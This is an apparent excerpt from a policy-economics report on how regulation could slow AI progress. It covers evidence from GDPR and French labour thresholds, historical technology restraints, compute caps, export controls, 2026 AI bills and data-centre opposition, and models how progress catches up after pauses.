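### Rules that slow innovation without stopping it

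Famous cases mostly concern bans and collapses. Ordinary regulation usually has smaller effects, and economists can sometimes measure them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It covers any app with users in the EU, so developers could not avoid it by moving out of the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by about half.

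Most of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps probably matter more. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future hits. In the economists' model, the law reduces long-run app use by about a third, along with the benefit people get from apps. That figure leaves out any gains in privacy. The evidence also depends heavily on timing, so Google's own changes to its store around then could explain some of the drop.

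French labour law imposes many extra obligations on companies when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council, so a company with 48 employees has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of companies filing patents drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their exports rose, companies just below it also increased their patenting much less than others did.

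The economists fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by about 5.4 per cent. If economic growth falls in proportion, a rate of 2 per cent a year becomes 1.89 per cent, and output after 50 years is about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Almost all the lost innovation was in minor improvements. Companies near the threshold still pursued major inventions, presumably because a big enough success makes the extra obligations worth accepting.

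A rule that makes all research a fixed percentage less productive lowers only θ in the Jones law, so it slows progress without preventing acceleration. To prevent acceleration, a rule would have to reduce research productivity by a larger percentage as the technology improves, or cut off an input that research depends on.

### Why some restraints worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also succeeded, though it doesn't fit the usual pattern. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Demand was strong, yet production of these and similar substances has since fallen by about 99 per cent.

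| Technology | Whom governments had to restrain | How easily others could notice | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A small number of specialised laboratories | Hard before a birth, easy after | Very weak | No confirmed births |
| Supersonic flight over land | Airlines and a few manufacturers | People for miles around hear it | Limited by cost | No regular civil flights in the US |
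| Modified crops in Europe | Seed companies and farmers | Crops stand in open fields, and tests are cheap | Weak among shoppers, stronger among some farmers | Little cultivation, large imports |
| CFCs | A few dozen chemical companies | Production takes large factories | Strong, but substitutes existed | Almost eliminated |
| Strong encryption | Anyone who could program | Copying leaves little trace | Strong and rising | Spread worldwide |

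The restraints that worked mostly applied to few producers and to activities that are hard to hide. Encryption had neither feature. Weak demand helped in several cases, but a restraint can also survive strong demand if people can get what they want in another way, as with CFCs, where refrigerators still worked with the new chemicals. These features tend to appear together, and with only five cases it is impossible to say how much each one contributes.

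The answer also depends on which cases one chooses. Someone who starts with technologies that stalled will find plenty of laws and may overstate their effect, as people do with the 1973 ban. Starting with laws that governments failed to enforce, such as Prohibition or the rules against sharing music files, makes regulation look weak. Restraints on things hardly anyone wanted are also easy to miss, because nobody tries to get around them. A fairer sample would include every serious attempt to restrain a technology, and would record how much people wanted the technology and what it cost before the law changed.

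## How regulation could slow or stop AI progress

Limits on AI could mostly work, as those on CFCs did, or mostly fail, as those on encryption did, depending on what governments try to limit. Large data centres, like chemical factories, are few and hard to hide, while algorithms are as easy to copy as an encryption program. Rules also affect different parts of the feedback loop in which AI progress leads to more progress, and some that would slow AI a great deal would leave the loop intact.

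### Where each rule acts

A cap on training compute limits the size of the models that companies can train. It stops one factor in effective compute from growing, but not the other, algorithmic efficiency. It also may not prevent self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition needs no extra compute.

Limits on research compute would reduce the number of experiments. Experiments use most of companies' research and development compute, so these limits could slow progress more than a cap on training runs would. The effect depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence on that is inconclusive.

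A ban on using AI to improve AI would stop gains in capability from speeding up research. AI could still improve, but only as fast as human researchers could improve it. Such a ban would be hard to define, because AI now does so much routine work at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for its own coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. A strict ban would disrupt ordinary programming, while a loose one might let AI keep contributing to most of the research that improves it.

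Export controls reduce the computing power available in particular countries. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so the chips that a Chinese company can't buy would probably go to someone else. These controls therefore affect who leads more than the worldwide pace of AI progress. Refusing permits for data centres can slow the growth of computing power for every purpose, including experiments, training and serving customers.

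Rules on deployment, such as a requirement to get approval before releasing a model, reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor frictions in deployment will slow it. A tax that takes a tenth of AI revenue every year delays progress, but a given improvement in AI still raises revenue by the same percentage, so the tax does not weaken the loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A rule that gets stricter as models become more capable weakens this loop because each improvement then raises revenue by a smaller percentage.

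When progress is only just sustaining itself, a small change can be enough to make it fade. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models, progress just sustains itself if each one per cent gain in efficiency funds 0.2 per cent more chips. If approval rules lowered that to 0.18 per cent, progress would fade. However, companies can use unreleased models for their own research, so rules on public release don't affect the loop in which AI helps improve AI software.

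### How a cap on compute erodes

If governments forbid training runs larger than today's largest but algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a company training at the limit will have ten times as much effective compute after about 2.1 years and 100 times as much after 4.2. Without the cap, the largest runs would also grow about fivefold a year, and the tenfold gain would take about ten months. The cap therefore slows progress considerably, but it doesn't hold capability at a fixed level.

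If the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third each year, governments trying to hold capabilities fixed by limiting training compute would have to lower the limit at the same rate, to 1/81 of its original level after four years. They would have to monitor more organisations as the limit fell. If computing per dollar also grows 1.5-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $2.4 million in four years, which many organisations could afford.

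Efficiency might not keep tripling, though, because a cap would stop companies from getting more out of methods that depend on scale. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, as it has for small models, the tenfold gain would take 5.7 years. Developers might improve efficiency faster if the cap led them to look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

How long a cap limits AI progress also depends on who does the research. The table gives the time until a fixed cap allows ten times the effective compute, under the Jones law with λ = 1. In every row, efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

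| What else the rules fix | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and efficiency keeps tripling each year | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Research staff and chips, with people doing the research | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Research staff and chips, with AI doing all the research | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |

Freezing staff and chips makes the cap last two to four times as long if people do the research. If AI does it, that benefit disappears, because each efficiency gain lets AI do more research on the same chips. A cap on compute would therefore last much longer if automated research were also banned. The last row assumes that progress depends only on thinking, so it overstates the problem if experiments are a bottleneck.

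### Laws and proposals in late 2026

Most of the measures that would restrain AI progress directly were still proposals in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal status | What it limits or would limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Sales of AI that breaks its rules |
| US controls on chip exports to China | In force | Computing power in China |
| Local bans on data centres | In force where voters or officials passed them | Sites |
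| Chinese export controls on AI technologies | Draft, but exporters must already register | Spread of methods and models abroad |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Advanced AI, including AI that automates AI research |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill in the US Congress | New and upgraded data centres |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bill in a US Senate committee | Technology exports |
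| Manchester Compact | British diplomatic aim for 2027 | Not yet settled |

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model have extra duties, including assessing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Like a cap on training calculations, this threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 4 × 10²³ calculations, without automatically triggering the extra duties. The European Commission can adjust the threshold to keep up.

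The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Those rules mainly affect revenue, so the delay would slightly reduce the Act's already modest effect on the pace of AI research.

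Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such AI permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

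The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. This provision would restrict the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. It covers models that a company only uses internally, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason objects that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. That is a fair objection to the wording. A narrower law could target research that AI does without human direction, but legislators would still have to define such research, and this bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

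Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

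Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip the rules had kept out of China, to approved customers there. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bipartisan bill, would add oversight of exports to "high-risk actors" and went to a Senate committee in April.

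China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. Controls like these could slow the exchange of improvements between Chinese and foreign developers, but they don't limit what Chinese companies may build.

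Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these aims would necessarily slow research, but independent checks could make later limits easier to enforce.

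### Local opposition to data centres

Local governments in the United States are already stopping data center projects. Relae counted 16 projects worth about $64 billion that were cancelled after community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

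Counts that include delays are larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. It described this as a lasting shift rather than a temporary spike. But Data Center Watch's second-quarter count, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion.

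Outright cancellations have clearly increased over a longer period. Fortune (2026) reports 6 in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. The dollar values are less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a total of $85 billion for the three years to mid-2026, which is hard to reconcile with $64 billion in the following quarter unless the projects have become much larger or the trackers count differently.

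Opposition to data centres now affects politics too. Voters in dozens of American cities approved restrictions or bans on them in the November midterm elections, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). DCD's *NBC exit poll* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters polled said AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. By the spring, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban.

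Local opposition to data centres still seems to have had little effect on total computing power. Projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, whereas Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites a forecast that American data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, though local approval had become a constraint alongside power. Local votes don't always stop a project. Construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

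Opposition lowers the growth rate of computing power only if it blocks a rising share of projects. Suppose it blocks a tenth of new capacity every year and companies don't build any of it elsewhere. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it would then stay about six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. Blocking 30 per cent every year would put it less than five months behind.

A national moratorium would have a much larger effect. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one on "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centres (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*), which would last until Congress passed a law on AI safety. Without the ban on upgrading, companies could keep adding computing capacity at existing sites by replacing old chips. Companies could still build abroad, although the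 bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

### Whether limits would hold

People who think governments could enforce limits on AI point to how few companies make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the leading AI processors. The largest data centres are also easy to spot in satellite images. But unlike CFCs, the most advanced AI has no harmless substitute that customers would accept.

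Rivalry between states is the main political obstacle to such regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues against an American moratorium on the ground that China isn't slowing down. Trump has also described AI as a race and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. This argument is stronger against a ban in one country than against an agreement that each side can verify. Sanders and Casar's bill calls for international agreements, but its pause would take effect without them, and Casar says some critics dislike that.

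Some AI company leaders have said they would support slowing development if others slowed too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis as saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and in September he called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. But if everyone waits for the others, development can continue at full speed even when most of the people in charge would prefer to slow it.

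Open-weight models and efficient algorithms are harder to contain than chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model, and no government can recall the copies. A better training method may be simple enough to describe in a short paper or for one employee to remember. Limits on chips would still restrict what people could do with these models and methods, but the restriction would weaken each year as efficiency improved.

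Limits on the largest training runs seem enforceable for some years if the United States and China both take part. A ban on automated research would be harder to police because the same chips can serve customers or run research agents, and an agent writing code for a bank does much the same work as one writing code for its own developer. Inspectors would need access to companies' internal records, including records of how they divide their computing power.

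### Delays, slower growth and catch-up

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A one-year delay leaves it a year behind its old path, but it then grows as fast as before. If a rule cuts growth to about 3.2-fold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, effective compute falls another half-year behind every year. During a complete halt, it falls another year behind for each year the halt lasts.

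Disputes over individual sites mostly cause delays, while a fixed cap on training compute lowers the growth rate. A lasting halt would require every country able to train advanced models either to stop algorithmic progress as well or to keep tightening the cap. No regulation in force in late 2026 came close to that.

Even a complete halt to training may only delay AI progress, because chips and ideas may accumulate in the meantime. Suppose the law forbids all large training runs for two years, but companies keep increasing compute and algorithmic efficiency at the usual rates of fivefold and threefold a year. The first run after the pause could then use 25 times the compute of the last run before it, with algorithms 9 times as efficient, for 225 times the effective compute. AI would have to make three years' progress in one year to return to its old path. At the same rates, the six-month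 pause that more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists requested in 2023 would allow a nearly fourfold jump in effective compute.

AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a long pause. Companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still need many to serve customers. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if researchers couldn't test them in large training runs. If algorithms alone kept improving, the jump after two years would be at most ninefold.

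Progress could partly catch up even if research also stops, because the easier discoveries would still be there when it resumes. Under the Jones law with λ at 1, if the available researchers and chips tripled each year during a two-year halt, research would restart at nine times its former pace. It would then slow as the easier discoveries ran out.

Governments could reduce the jump in training compute after a pause by limiting chip production during the pause or by raising the cap in steps. If they froze training compute for two years and then let the limit rise fivefold a year, the largest runs would stay two years behind their old path instead of growing 25-fold at once. Companies would have a strong incentive to push for a faster increase, because their unused chips would be losing value.
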